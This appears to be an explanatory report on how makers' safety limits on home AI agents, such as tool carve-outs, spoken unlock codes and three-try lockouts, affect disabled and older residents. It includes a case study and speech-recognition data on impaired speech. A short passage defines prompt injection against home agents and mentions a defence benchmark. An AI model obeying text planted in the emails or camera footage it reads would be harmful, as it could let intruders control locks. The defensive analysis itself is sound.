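# Safety restrictions on home AI agents and the disabled and older people who rely on them

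## Home AI agents, the people who depend on them and the limits they meet

A home agent is software that takes spoken or typed requests and operates devices in a home, such as lights, heating, blinds, locks, garage doors and alarms. The best-known examples, Amazon's Alexa and Google's Gemini, run on smart speakers and phones. Most home agents now use a large language model, an AI system that produces text and can also produce commands for other software. Most households use a home agent for convenience, but a person who cannot walk to a switch, turn a key or hold a phone may have no other way to operate these devices without calling for help. Makers restrict the actions that would do the most harm if the wrong person requested them, especially unlocking the front door. These restrictions therefore affect some of the actions that such a person most needs.

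### From a spoken request to a moving bolt

Suppose someone says "unlock the front door" to a smart speaker. Its microphone picks up sound continuously, but the device waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google" before passing on what follows. A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. Engineers grade recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word in this four-word request gives a rate of 25%, and if that word is "unlock", the other three are not enough to carry out the request. People with dysarthria, which is speech made unclear by weak or poorly controlled muscles, often meet their first obstacle here, before any safety rule applies.

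The language model then works out which device and which operation the words refer to. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, models this process in a simulated home. The agent can first query the home for its rooms, the devices in each room, and each device's current state and available operations. It then issues a structured command that names a device, an operation and any settings. If the device has no such operation, or a setting is out of range, the simulator rejects the command and leaves the home unchanged.

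Google's *Secondary User Verification* gives developers a format for lock commands that contains the lock's identifier, the command name "LockUnlock" and a single setting, "lock", with the value "false". Under Amazon's scheme, the command goes to the lock maker's servers. Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons* specifies that every request carries an access token, a digital credential created when the customer linked the two accounts. The token identifies the account but not the person speaking. The servers pass the command to the lock, a motor turns the bolt, and the lock reports that the door is locked, unlocked or jammed. Amazon gives lock makers five seconds to complete these steps before they must send an interim reply.

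### What language models changed

Older assistants matched speech against set phrases. Google's *Gemini for Home*, which announces the agent replacing Google Assistant on the company's speakers and displays, says customers had to use "rigid, specific commands". The new agent accepts "turn off all the lights, except for the office lights", and uses "I'm about to cook" to infer which lights the user means. In the Google Home app, one typed or spoken sentence can lock the front door and turn on all the lights except those in the kitchen, and another can set up a routine that locks the door every day at sunset. This helps people who tire when speaking, or who forget what the installer named each lamp, more than it helps the average customer.

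The agent also takes in more than speech. It handles calendars and shopping lists, describes doorbell camera footage, and searches hours of recorded video to answer questions. It can also read email if the user has connected an account. Much of this material comes from outsiders, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction.

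Reliability varies with the kind of request. *SMH-Bench* tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85% overall in the better of its two test settings, with 94% on single explicit commands, such as "Unlock the front door", and 64% on automations, which are rules that run at a set time or when a sensor trips. A user with little movement has good reason to want an automation that opens the door whenever a particular carer is due.

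### Five kinds of limit

The most direct limit is the carve-out, an action that the device could perform but the maker bars the agent from taking. Google's help page for the Gemini phone app gives unlocking a door as an example, and rules out any action on a security device that needs a PIN. In *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, Willison (2024) quoted an earlier version of the page that listed gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and took it as a sign that Google had given at least some thought to prompt injection.

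A developer can build a carve-out by not giving the agent a tool for the excluded action. A home agent acts only through its tools, the small programs that carry its commands to devices. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) used hand-written tools to connect its agent to Home Assistant, a home-automation program, so that a confused or manipulated model would have fewer harmful actions available. It still kept every critical device out of the test home. An agent cannot use a tool that does not exist, so this kind of carve-out holds against arguments, tricks and planted text, but it also blocks the resident's own requests.

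Google softens its carve-out by having the agent send the user to a phone app or another control when it declines an action. Asked to unlock a door, the Gemini app opens the Google Home app or offers a link to it. This hand-off works for anyone who can reach the phone, see the screen and touch the right spot. Phones' accessibility features also make it work for some people who can do none of this unaided. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, counts the smartphone as assistive technology on a par with a hearing aid or a white cane, and adds that smart home devices in social care often cannot work properly without one. The hand-off is therefore no obstacle for some disabled users but amounts to a refusal for others.

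A spoken code is a PIN that the user must say aloud before the agent carries out a guarded action. In Google's sample dialogue for a lock, the assistant asks for the security code and the lock maker's servers check the answer. If the code is wrong, the assistant asks again, and after too many failures it tells the user to finish in the device's app. The servers cannot distinguish a wrong code from a correct one that the speech recogniser transcribed incorrectly. A resident with unclear speech can therefore say the correct code several times and still have to use a touchscreen.

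Confirmation is a less demanding safeguard, in which the agent asks a yes-or-no question before acting. For example, when a user switches an air conditioner to heating, Google's assistant asks whether they are sure about 28 degrees. This catches slips and misheard words. It shows that the speaker wants the action but not who the speaker is, because anyone within earshot can say yes, and Google advises developers against relying on it for security devices.

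Last, a maker can ship a feature switched off and leave the customer to enable it. Alexa cannot unlock a door until someone changes the lock's settings in the Alexa app. According to the lock maker Schlage (2023), that person must log in, enter the account password, turn on voice unlocking and choose a four-digit PIN, which the user must then speak every time. A relative or an installer can do this setup once for the resident. But somebody has to know that the setting exists, and the person who would benefit most may be the least able to work through the menus alone.

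### Who relies on voice control

Google's help page describes home controls as "for convenience only" and warns users not to depend on Gemini where a failure to start or stop something could injure them. Many disabled and older people use the same products for more than convenience. Surveys mostly measure how many people use voice control, not how many depend on it, so the figures below give the size of the larger group that includes dependent users.

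People with limited movement have the clearest need for home AI agents. Before smart speakers, those with severe paralysis relied on environmental control units, which let them operate doors, lights, calls and appliances. Mass-market speakers now do some of this. In a 2022 YouGov poll of more than 1,000 British adults with a physical or sensory disability, reported by Avery, 20% of those with a mobility impairment used smart speakers to control appliances, twice the share five years before. The figure is old, and Amazon, which commissioned the poll, sells the speakers.

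The evidence on low vision is better. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled Americans, conducted for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025. All respondents already used AI at least occasionally, and 88% used voice assistants, with little difference between disabled and nondisabled people. Among voice assistant users, 81% of blind and low-vision people started or stopped household routines by voice, compared with 59% of sighted people, and 82% dictated messages, compared with 54%.

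In the survey, however, disabled respondents were no more likely than others to control appliances by voice, which weakens any claim that disabled people in general run their homes by speaking. The result is weaker evidence about people who cannot use their hands, because the sample included only 159 people with a physical disability and 31 with a speech disability, and 72% of all respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. Some respondents also found that voice assistants misunderstood them or stopped working after an update, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's plain-language summary.

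In a survey by Vision Australia, a charity for blind and low-vision people, 28.8% of the 1,145 respondents used Google Home speakers, and use was more common among younger respondents. One respondent in their nineties said they needed another person's help with anything they could not do by voice.

Frail people make up a larger group. The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 Americans aged 50 and over in February 2025. In the past year, 51% had used a voice assistant, and 80% of those users said it helped them live independently and safely at home, though only 28% called it very beneficial. About 35% had used AI-powered security equipment such as smart locks, cameras and alarms, and nearly all of them said it helped in the same way. AARP, the American association for older people, surveyed 3,838 adults online in September and October 2025. According to AARP,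 35% of those over 50 owned a home assistant, and three quarters of Americans in that age group want to stay in their homes long term.

European figures are lower. Euronews (2025) reported from official data that 16% of people in the EU used a voice assistant on a smart speaker in 2024. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) found that 12% used internet-connected home security devices, and that 45% of people aged 65 to 74 used any connected device, compared with 84% of those aged 16 to 24. The survey's population figures stop at age 74, so they leave out the people most relevant to this report. Disability rises steeply after that age. Eurostat's *Find out more about people with disabilities in the EU* (2025) gives a rate of 23.9% for everyone aged 16 and over and 72.3% for those aged 85 and over.

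Memory loss creates a different need. *How carers can use Amazon Echo and other smart tech to support*, written by Crossland for the British consumer group Which?, described carers who set up speakers to announce when to take tablets. The speaker names the task, so the listener doesn't have to work out what an alarm means. A person who needs that reminder may also be unable to recall a four-digit code, even if they speak clearly.

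### When the guard gets it wrong

A check on who may open a door can refuse the rightful user (a false rejection) or let in someone else (a false acceptance). A stricter check, such as a longer code or a closer voice match, usually makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. A carve-out, under which the agent never opens the door, prevents all false acceptances but rejects the resident every time they ask.

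How strict the check ought to be depends on what each error costs:

expected cost = (resident's requests × false rejection rate × cost of a refusal) + (intruder's attempts × false acceptance rate × cost of an intrusion)

The same rate of wrongful refusals can harm some residents far more than others. Suppose a safety check wrongly refuses 5% of requests to unlock a door, and a resident makes four such requests a day. The resident is then wrongly refused about once every five days. Someone who can use a key loses ten seconds. Someone who can't turn a key has to wait outside until another person comes, or is stuck inside during a fire.

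The error rate often differs as well. When a recogniser handles someone's speech badly, a second attempt tends to fail for the same reason as the first. "Please try again" would be a fair remedy if errors were independent, because at a 5% error rate, three tries in a row would all fail only once in 8,000 times.

Disability can also make a false acceptance more dangerous. A person who cannot get out of bed cannot run from an intruder or wrestle a phone back. Dependent users therefore have more to lose from both false acceptances and false rejections, and weaker locks would address only the second. A maker that writes one rule for all its customers will tend to set it for those who can use a key if the agent refuses to open the door.

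Poor measurement can hide the imbalance. *PromptShield Home* (2026), a pilot test of defences for home agents, consists mostly of situations where the right response is to do nothing. A program that never acts would score 82% for accuracy, so the paper reports safety and usefulness separately. If a maker counted only break-ins prevented, the same program would get a perfect score.

A maker who loosens a limit for one person risks loosening it for an intruder too. Shortening or dropping the code helps anyone the agent can hear, including a stranger at an open window. To treat the resident and the stranger differently, the system needs evidence that only the resident can supply, through something they are able to do. It also has to learn what the resident cannot do, which is personal information. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed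 12 disabled Americans about what they tell AI assistants. The participants mostly stated a need tied to a task and kept their diagnosis to themselves, and they wanted a say over where the information went afterwards. A resident who needs a different way to unlock a door would likewise have to tell the system only that they can't use a phone.

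## Smart speakers in the home of a young man with Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that gradually destroys muscle, mostly in boys and men. Some young adults with it can no longer walk or lift their arms but still speak clearly, so voice control suits them. For *Smart Speakers as an Environmental Control Unit for Severe Motor Dependence* (2024), Tavares, Inácio and colleagues installed two consumer speakers in the home of one such man in Portugal, whom they call S.T., and then asked him and his parents what had changed.

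### The household before the speakers

S.T. was 22. He drove a powered wheelchair but could not, without help, get into it, turn over in bed or carry an object across a room. He could use a games controller once someone had rested his arms on the table and put the controller in his hands. He had no cognitive difficulties. His speech was clear but quiet because his breathing muscles were weak. At night he wore a nasal mask connected to a ventilator. His mother had stopped working to look after him, his father ran his business from the family's property, and no paid carer came in.

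He spent most of the day at a table in the living room with a console, a television, a laptop and a lamp. He had to ask someone for help with the remote control to turn on the television. He often could not use his phone because it was elsewhere in the house and he could not fetch it. At night he needed turning at least twice, and he called out until a parent woke. His voice was so faint that his parents had to stay half alert for it.

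### What the researchers installed

With a Google Nest Mini speaker in the living room and another in the bedroom, S.T. could operate two smart bulbs, a second living-room lamp, a fan or heater, and the television. The equipment came from several makers, so it needed three phone apps, an account for each, and a hub to translate between two wireless standards. The lamp and the fan ran from smart plugs, which can only supply or cut the power, so someone had to point the fan and set its speed beforehand.

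The researchers used Google's app to train the speaker on S.T.'s voice in the bedroom while he was wearing his ventilator mask, because the mask changes how he sounds. A family that bought the same speaker in a shop would probably not have thought to train it with the mask on.

### What changed for S.T. and his parents

S.T. could now go to his room alone in the dark and turn on the light as he arrived. He could play music at night, look things up and switch on the television without asking anyone. He could also call his parents through the speaker, using Google's Duo service. He could send a message from the bedroom to the living-room speaker, and his mother heard it in the kitchen at the far end of the house. His father said he now felt able to work outside when S.T.'s mother was out, whereas before he would have had to stay indoors.

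The questionnaire results were less favourable. S.T. still scored as severely dependent in everyday activities, which is unsurprising because a speaker cannot help him wash, dress or get into a wheelchair. His rating of his social relationships fell from 60% to 33%. His mother's score for carer burden (higher is worse) rose from 13.6% to 18.2%, and his father's rose from 11.4% to 14.4%. The paper's abstract reports reduced demands on the carers. The interviews support this for particular tasks, but the burden scores do not. S.T. also had a respiratory illness during the observation period, which Tavares and colleagues say may have affected everyone's scores. The scores therefore cannot show whether the speakers helped or harmed the family overall.

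Distance or a blocked nose could also make the speakers mishear people. Sometimes S.T. spoke clearly and got the wrong response, but someone else then said the same words and got the right one. The family had to imitate Brazilian intonation because the software handled European Portuguese poorly. These errors matter little when S.T. is controlling a lamp, but they would matter more if he had to say a code to get through a door.

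### Doors, calls for help and the ventilator

No device in the house opened or locked a door. Tavares and colleagues do not discuss doors, but they chose the two rooms where S.T. spent most of his time, and a parent was nearly always at home to let people in. S.T. regretted that the speaker could not open a window, which would have required a motor that the budget did not cover. He therefore never asked for the kind of action that makers restrict most heavily, so his case cannot show how a household copes when a home agent refuses a request.

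S.T. could call his parents for help, and he learned to set audible signals for when he needed a carer, but the researchers describe no link to the emergency services or a monitoring centre. They left the ventilator unconnected and give no reason. A smart plug on the ventilator would have been dangerous because it could only have cut the power.

When disabled people choose the tasks themselves, they often choose ones involving doors. Ding, Morris and colleagues, in *Mainstream Smart Home Technology–Based Intervention to Enhance Functional Independence*, equipped the homes of 17 American users of powered wheelchairs with consumer devices. Each participant picked up to ten tasks from a list or added their own. Of the 127 tasks the team addressed, 11 were locking and unlocking doors, ten were controlling lights, nine were answering the door and eight were opening and closing doors. After training,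 participants reported that they could do 95 of the 127 tasks without the help they had needed before. The therapists who delivered the programme also collected these answers, which may have made the answers more favourable.

### What one case can show

S.T.'s case shows that a man with almost no useful movement can run part of a home through ordinary speakers. This also helped his father, who could work outside because his son could reach him. One case cannot show how many others would benefit. S.T. had clear speech, an internet connection, two parents at home and a research team to make everything work together. The researchers excluded anyone who continuously used a ventilator through the mouth, because it affects speech.

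A randomised trial gives better evidence of cause and effect, but the one closest to this subject took place in a hospital. In *The Effects of Home Automation on Personal and Social Autonomies*, Maresca, Latella and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 Italian patients with spinal cord injuries to two groups of 25. Both groups had 24 one-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group had conventional training, such as arranging beads, handling zips and cooking. The other practised cooking, washing up and showering in a room with motorised kitchen units, an adjustable bathroom and a central control system.

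Both groups improved, but the automation group improved significantly more on depression, anxiety and daily activities (p < 0.001 for each). The trial was unblinded, which could have biased the answers to the mood questionnaires. The automation group also practised in a realistic kitchen and bathroom, so some of the benefit may have come from that practice. And because the patients trained with a therapist beside them, the trial gives little evidence of whether they would use such equipment alone at home.

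Sime, Bissoli and colleagues (2021), in *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment*, tested home use with six severely disabled people in Brazil. Each had a laptop for a week with an eye tracker, a camera that detects where on the screen the user is looking. They could operate a television, radio, fan or lights by resting their gaze on an icon. Four of the six used it. Their average rating of how well they could control the television rose from 3 to 8.5 on a ten-point scale.

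The other two never used it, yet they called it useful and answered all the questionnaires favourably. The researchers learned this only from the system's logs. Among the four users, the woman with the most severe loss of movement used the system on five days, more than anyone else, but gave it the lowest ratings, some of them through her mother. A man who rated his control of the television and fan 10 out of 10 used the system on two days. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor guide to whether people use their equipment, including the excellent usability score of 92.5 out of 100 that S.T. gave his speakers.

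Sime and colleagues suggest several reasons why the two participants did not use the system. Both had become disabled as adults and were struggling to accept it. Both had little experience with technology, and their carers were not closely involved. The design made the carers' limited involvement a bigger problem, because a carer had to start the laptop, position its table and calibrate the eye tracker before the user could change the channel independently. A smart speaker avoids this difficulty once someone has set it up.

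Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, studied longer use by someone with a different disability, an Italian woman with Down syndrome who used an Amazon Echo Pop speaker at home for nine months. She made roughly 600 to 850 requests and responses in most months and showed no sign of losing interest. The share of commands she had to repeat after a failure fell from about 20% at first to under 10% by the end. Senette attributes this to the woman adapting to Alexa. Some commands stayed difficult because they required words she did not normally use, such as "notification".

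The woman completed 1,280 of the 1,350 tasks that Alexa reminded her to do, including taking all 270 doses of medication. Her carer estimated that she had previously responded to about half of the reminders to take it. That figure is only an estimate, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Smart-home commands made up a small share of her use, and neither this study nor S.T.'s reports anything about doors.

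### A consumer speaker or a dedicated unit

Health services still provide dedicated environmental control units for people like S.T. NHS England's *Environmental Control Equipment for Patients with Complex Disability (All Ages)* (2018) describes the process. A team of therapists, doctors and technical staff assesses the person, usually at home, and may arrange a trial. The health service then lends the equipment long term, services it about once a year, and trains the user and carers. The equipment should normally arrive within 18 weeks, and the service should fix any broken critical function within 48 hours.

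A speaker bought from a shop comes with none of this, but a therapist can add much of it. Ding and colleagues did so with two assessment sessions and an average of 5.6 training sessions per person. Thirteen of their 17 participants already owned some smart-home equipment, but three had put devices away because they could not set them up. Even the therapists found that connecting devices took longer than expected, which left less time for training.

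The devices and their installation cost an average of $3,308 per person in the American study, or $2,234 without automatic door openers, not including the therapists' time. Ding and colleagues say this is substantially less than dedicated equipment costs, but they give no price for a dedicated unit for comparison. Thom and Squire, two occupational therapists in the English health service, explain in *Environmental Control Services* that their service lends dedicated units but does not supply Alexa. An English patient can therefore pay more to use Alexa than to use a dedicated unit, even if Alexa is the cheaper technology.

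In England, North Bristol NHS Trust's *Electronic Assistive Technology Provision Criteria* allow specialist equipment when simpler, non-customised solutions are unsuitable. Someone who manages well with a shop-bought speaker could therefore fail to qualify for a dedicated unit and the repair service that comes with it.

University Hospitals of Derby and Burton's *Electronic Assistive Technology (EAT)* lists call alarms, door openers and door releases among the things users can control. But funding for doors is split. NHS England does not pay for the opener or a replacement lock, so that money usually has to come from elsewhere, such as a government grant for adapting homes.

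If the internet had failed, S.T. would have lost voice control of his lights, fan and television, along with his calls, because smart speakers send most requests to the maker's servers for interpretation. The wall switches would still have worked, but he could not reach them. A simple dedicated unit could still control a television, because it can send infrared signals straight to the set, as a remote control does. More complex units rely on the internet for some functions. Thom and Squire describe one built on an Android tablet, which would lose WhatsApp and other online services but has its own mobile phone for calls.

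Google and Amazon can remotely change what their speakers do, and an update may remove a function someone depends on. S.T.'s calls ran on Duo, which has since become Google Meet. Thom and Squire describe one client for whom an engineer visited to reprogram the dedicated equipment. Dedicated units that run on a tablet or the client's own phone are more exposed to remote changes, because the maker of the operating system can update it.

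### Keeping a second means of control

Therapists do not consider dedicated equipment reliable enough to use alone either. Thom and Squire carry out a risk assessment whenever a client wants a way to call a carer. They ask why the person might call, who would respond, and what could go wrong. They say nobody should depend on the equipment in a life-threatening situation. A repair may take 48 hours, so every client must have another plan for that time.

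The backup should not share the main system's weak points, as a second smart speaker would in an internet outage. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *electronic aids daily living*, a guide from an American rehabilitation hospital, lists several alternatives, including a buzzer operated by a single switch, a pager, and a pendant that connects to a 24-hour monitoring service. Rehab Management's *master of the environment* advises therapists to plan separately for the day, when the person is usually in a wheelchair, and for the night, when they may be unable to move in bed. S.T. could press buttons on a games controller, so a switch beside his hand and a buzzer in his parents' room might have let him call them without the internet. A therapist would have to check whether he could press the switch lying down.

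A smart device can also remove an existing backup. Ding and colleagues decided against voice-controlled showers because the products on sale overrode the manual controls. If one had failed, the user might have had no way to adjust the water.

Disabled people give similar reasons for wanting a choice of controls. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Freedom to Choose*, interviewed 12 people with limited use of their arms. One, who has a spinal cord injury, called opening his front door "the hardest thing ever" and wanted a door that opened as he approached. Others wanted touch controls as well as voice, because noise such as running water can drown out speech.

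A participant with muscular dystrophy wanted several control methods because his strength was declining. A technician had installed a control pad for his washing machine, but within a couple of years he could no longer reach the top row of buttons and did not know how to reprogram it. S.T. may similarly become unable to use voice control, since his disease also weakens the muscles he uses to breathe. NHS England calls for more frequent reviews when a condition is deteriorating quickly, so that the service can change the controls in time. A family that buys its own speaker has to notice the decline and arrange new controls itself.

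## The spoken code needed to unlock a door

Unlike the devices that S.T. controlled by voice, a smart lock could let a stranger into the house. Google and Amazon both require residents to say a code before they can unlock a door through a smart speaker. The code stops people who are within the speaker's hearing but do not know the number. It also prevents residents from unlocking the door by voice when they forget a digit or the speech recogniser mishears one.

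### Why unlocking by voice needs a code

In 2016 a man in Missouri had a smart lock that he could operate through Siri, Apple's voice assistant, on an iPad in his living room. According to Sophos News' *Siri opens “smart” lock to let neighbor walk into a locked house* (2016), a neighbour who wanted to borrow some flour stood at the front door and shouted to Siri to unlock it. The iPad picked up his voice, and the door unlocked. Apple recommended that owners turn on a passcode. The man refused because typing a code into the iPad would have defeated the purpose of a voice-controlled home, and he removed the lock instead.

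Until 2018, Alexa could lock a door and report whether it was locked, but could not unlock it. How-To Geek's *How to Unlock Your Smart Locks with Alexa* explains that unlocking by voice had been considered a security risk, which Amazon addressed by requiring a spoken code. The code was an improvement for people who cannot turn a key, because Alexa had previously refused to unlock doors for anyone.

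The code also prevents accidental unlocking. Ponticello, Fassl and Krombholz interviewed 16 Alexa users in Germany, Austria and Italy for *Exploring Authentication for Security-Sensitive Tasks on Smart Home Voice Assistants* (2021). Some valued the code because an assistant can mistake ordinary conversation for a command, and they could not imagine saying their code by chance.

### Google's rule, step by step

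Google's rule governs an exchange between Google's servers and those of the lock maker. In Google's own example it runs as follows:

1. The resident asks the assistant to unlock the door, and Google sends the unlock command to the lock maker's server.
2. The server leaves the bolt where it is and returns an error called "challengeNeeded", with a note that the challenge is a PIN.
3. The assistant asks, "Can I have your security code?"
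4. The resident says the digits. Google sends the same command again with the digits attached.
5. If the digits match the code, the server unlocks the door and reports that the lock is open and not jammed. If they do not match, the server returns a second error, and the assistant says that the code is incorrect and asks for it again.
6. After repeated failures the server can return "tooManyFailedAttempts". The assistant then tells the resident to complete the action in the lock maker's app.

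Google lets the lock maker decide how many tries to allow. The code in its example has six digits, but the rule doesn't specify a length. On a device that does not work by voice, the resident enters the code on the screen.

A developer may add a code to any device. For the following actions the developer must add one, or Google will not certify the product:

- unlocking a lock
- opening or closing a door, garage door, gate or window
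- disarming an alarm
- turning a camera on or off
- restarting a router, updating its software or changing its network settings

Google allows exceptions in some situations, for example when a key fob is near the door.

Locking a door or arming an alarm needs no code, though a developer can add a yes-or-no confirmation to either. Requiring a code to unlock a door but not to lock it makes sense as a defence against burglars, who gain nothing by locking a door. But a resident with unclear speech may lock the door by voice and then be unable to unlock it.

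The rule also covers motorised windows. S.T. wished his Google speaker could open a window. With the right motor it could have, but only after he said a code. As Google words the rule, he would also have needed the code to close the window.

### Amazon's rule and the three-try limit

Amazon leaves unlocking off by default, according to its developer page for locks, last modified on September 30, 2026. Even a lock maker testing its own product has to turn the feature on in the Alexa app. The page doesn't specify a code length or a limit on wrong attempts, so those details have to come from the companies whose products work with Alexa. The lock maker Solity still tells customers to create a four-digit PIN for unlocking by voice (support page, 2026). According to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*, a guide from a home security company, customers need one four-digit PIN to unlock the door,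 open the garage or disarm the alarm. Only one of the company's two Alexa add-ons supports these commands.

The limit of three wrong attempts dates from the feature's launch, when Consumer Reports described it. The latest dated confirmation for locks is Schlage's *What you need to know to use Amazon Alexa* (July 2023). After a third wrong PIN, Alexa turns off voice unlocking until someone logs in to the Alexa app and sets it up again. Arlo's *What is the Assistant PIN feature and how do I use it?* describes the same limit for disarming an alarm and adds that the account's owner must change the setting. For cars, Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires that even the correct PIN fail after three consecutive wrong ones, until the user resets it. The three-try limit therefore very probably still applies to door locks, although the latest direct evidence is three years old.

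Failure has worse consequences under Amazon's limit than in Google's example, where the resident has to finish one action in an app. With Amazon, the resident loses voice unlocking altogether until someone restores it. A relative can do that from another town, but the resident must first be able to contact them.

Consumer Reports describes the limit as covering failures by "you or another user", so other people's mistakes count too. A child in the living room or a stranger at an open window could say three wrong codes and leave the resident unable to unlock the door by voice. This would keep the stranger out, but it would also stop the resident from letting in their next carer by voice.

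### How well recognisers understand impaired speech

A spoken code depends on the speech recogniser, and researchers mostly measure recognisers by word error rate. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) shows how this measure can mislead. One recogniser turned "how do you spell exercise" into "how do you feel exercise", which is one error in five words, or 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which scores 40% but keeps the meaning. A home agent built on a language model can often work out the request from a transcript like the second. It cannot work out a misrecognised digit in a code, because three correct digits give no clue to the fourth.

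*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services in September 2025, using 732 recordings of eight people whose dysarthria came from cerebral palsy or ALS. Four of the services were conventional recognisers, and four were language models that accept sound, from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 families. The last two columns below combine the results of all eight services.

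| Dysarthria | Speakers | Word error rate, best to worst service | Recordings transcribed perfectly | Recordings with an error rate of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9–7.6% | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7–31.6% | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8–68.8% | 9.9% | 27.8% |

The best services understood people with mild dysarthria about as well as they understand typical speakers, for whom error rates are usually below 5%. For people with severe dysarthria, even the best service had an error rate above 50%. Average error rates for the four speakers with severe dysarthria ranged from 49% to 78%, so an installer could not predict from the diagnosis how well voice control would work.

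Language models did no better than conventional recognisers on severely dysarthric speech, although Alsayegh and Masood had thought the models might use context to make up for unclear sound. Some of the models' errors were also stranger. GPT-4o turned 38 of the 284 severe recordings into fluent text in a language other than English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,000 words from an eight-word sentence. Instructing the models to transcribe the English speech word for word lowered GPT-4o's error rate from 60% to 53% but did not help the Gemini models.

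The recordings probably make smart speakers seem more accurate than they would be in a home, because the people recorded wore head-mounted microphones, whereas a smart speaker has to pick up a resident's voice from across a room. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better. The results come from only eight people, so the exact percentages matter less than the steep rise from mild to severe.

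Training on impaired speech helps considerably. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects recordings from people with conditions that affect speech and shares them with researchers building recognisers. In its 2025 challenge, 22 teams tested their systems on recordings of people who were not in the training data. The best publicly available recogniser, without extra training, had a word error rate of 17.82%. Twelve teams beat that baseline, and the best had an error rate of 8.11%, less than half as high. As Zheng and colleagues point out, about three quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, so the result is a poor guide to how well the winning system would recognise the speech of someone with cerebral palsy.

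A second challenge followed in 2026. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced in August that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted it for its competition programme. The organisers balanced the mix of conditions better and made character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, the main measure. According to the project, this measure agrees better with human judgements and is more sensitive to differences in pronunciation.

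*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry with a word error rate of 11.69%, against a baseline of 21.53%. Both figures are higher than in 2025, but the two challenges tested different mixes of speakers, so the rise does not mean recognisers became worse. The team trained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. Versions for live use ran on ordinary processors with a typical delay of about a second, which would be fast enough for unlocking a door.

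Nguyen and colleagues also looked separately at the 26 speakers whom a standard recogniser understood worst. On new sentences from these speakers, training lowered the character error rate from 52% to 31%, the largest improvement of any group.

Their most encouraging result for spoken codes is that the character error rate was only 0.75% when the training data already included another recording of the same person saying the same sentence. For the 30 speakers whom the trained system recognised least accurately, the rate was 5.8%, compared with 29% on new sentences. A resident says the same code every day, and every code is drawn from only ten digits. A recogniser trained on recordings of that resident saying the digits might therefore work well even if it failed on most of their other speech.

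This needs testing before anyone relies on it. The two recordings of each sentence came from the same session, so they were probably more alike than recordings of a resident made in the morning and at night would be. Nguyen and colleagues present the value of personal recordings as a hypothesis, which has some support from earlier work. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) reports that Project Euphonia, a research project on impaired speech, substantially reduced word error rates by training each model on a single speaker. The project has also released free tools for recording phrases and training such a model. A family could build one, but it would help with the front door only if the maker of the speaker or lock let them connect it.

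Dementia can also make speech harder to recognise. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on recordings of 83 older Americans reading Alexa commands. The average word error rate was about 32% for people with dementia, 14% for people with mild cognitive impairment and 12% for those without cognitive impairment. The last two groups did not differ significantly. For people with dementia, Whisper recognised commands that operated devices less accurately than requests for reminders. A commercial product may do better, since the Echo uses a different recogniser and the larger version of Whisper narrowed the gap. But everyone was reading from a script, and Cohn and colleagues expect more errors when people with dementia have to find the words themselves.

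One command in that study was a request to call a ten-digit phone number. Cohn and colleagues left it out of the analysis because all the groups, including people with no impairment, had many errors on it. Some of these errors may have come from how the software wrote the number down, not from mishearing.

### The odds of getting a code through

Suppose the recogniser hears each digit correctly with probability *p*, and that errors are independent, so one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. A four-digit code then gets through on a single attempt with probability *p*⁴. The chance that all three attempts fail is (1 − *p*⁴)³, so the chance of success within three tries is:

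1 − (1 − *p*⁴)³

The table's last column shows how often a resident who unlocks the door four times a day would use up all three tries, if someone restored the feature immediately each time.

| Chance of hearing a digit correctly | Code works on first try | Code works within three tries | Average time between lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 99.99% | 11 years |
| 95% | 81% | 99% | 39 days |
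| 90% | 66% | 96% | 6 days |
| 80% | 41% | 79% | just over a day |
| 60% | 13% | 34% | less than half a day |

If a system recognises 95% of digits correctly, the resident would succeed within three tries 99% of the time. Under Amazon's rule, they would still lose voice unlocking about every six weeks. At 80%, they would lose it almost daily, and relatives are unlikely to keep restoring it.

Someone guessing a randomly chosen code has a 3 in 10,000 (0.03%) chance of getting it right, but many people choose codes that are easier to guess. Consumer Reports' head of privacy and security testing warned customers against codes such as 1-1-1-1.

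Allowing more tries is a much safer way to relax the rule than shortening the code, as long as errors in recognising the resident's digits are independent. By the same arithmetic, a resident whose digits are recognised correctly 60% of the time would have a 75% chance of success with ten tries, up from 34% with three, and a guesser's chance would rise to 0.1%. Keeping three tries but shortening the code to two digits would help the resident about as much, with a 74% chance of success, but the guesser's chance would rise to 3%.

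They usually are not. A recogniser that mishears someone's "nine" will tend to mishear it again a moment later.

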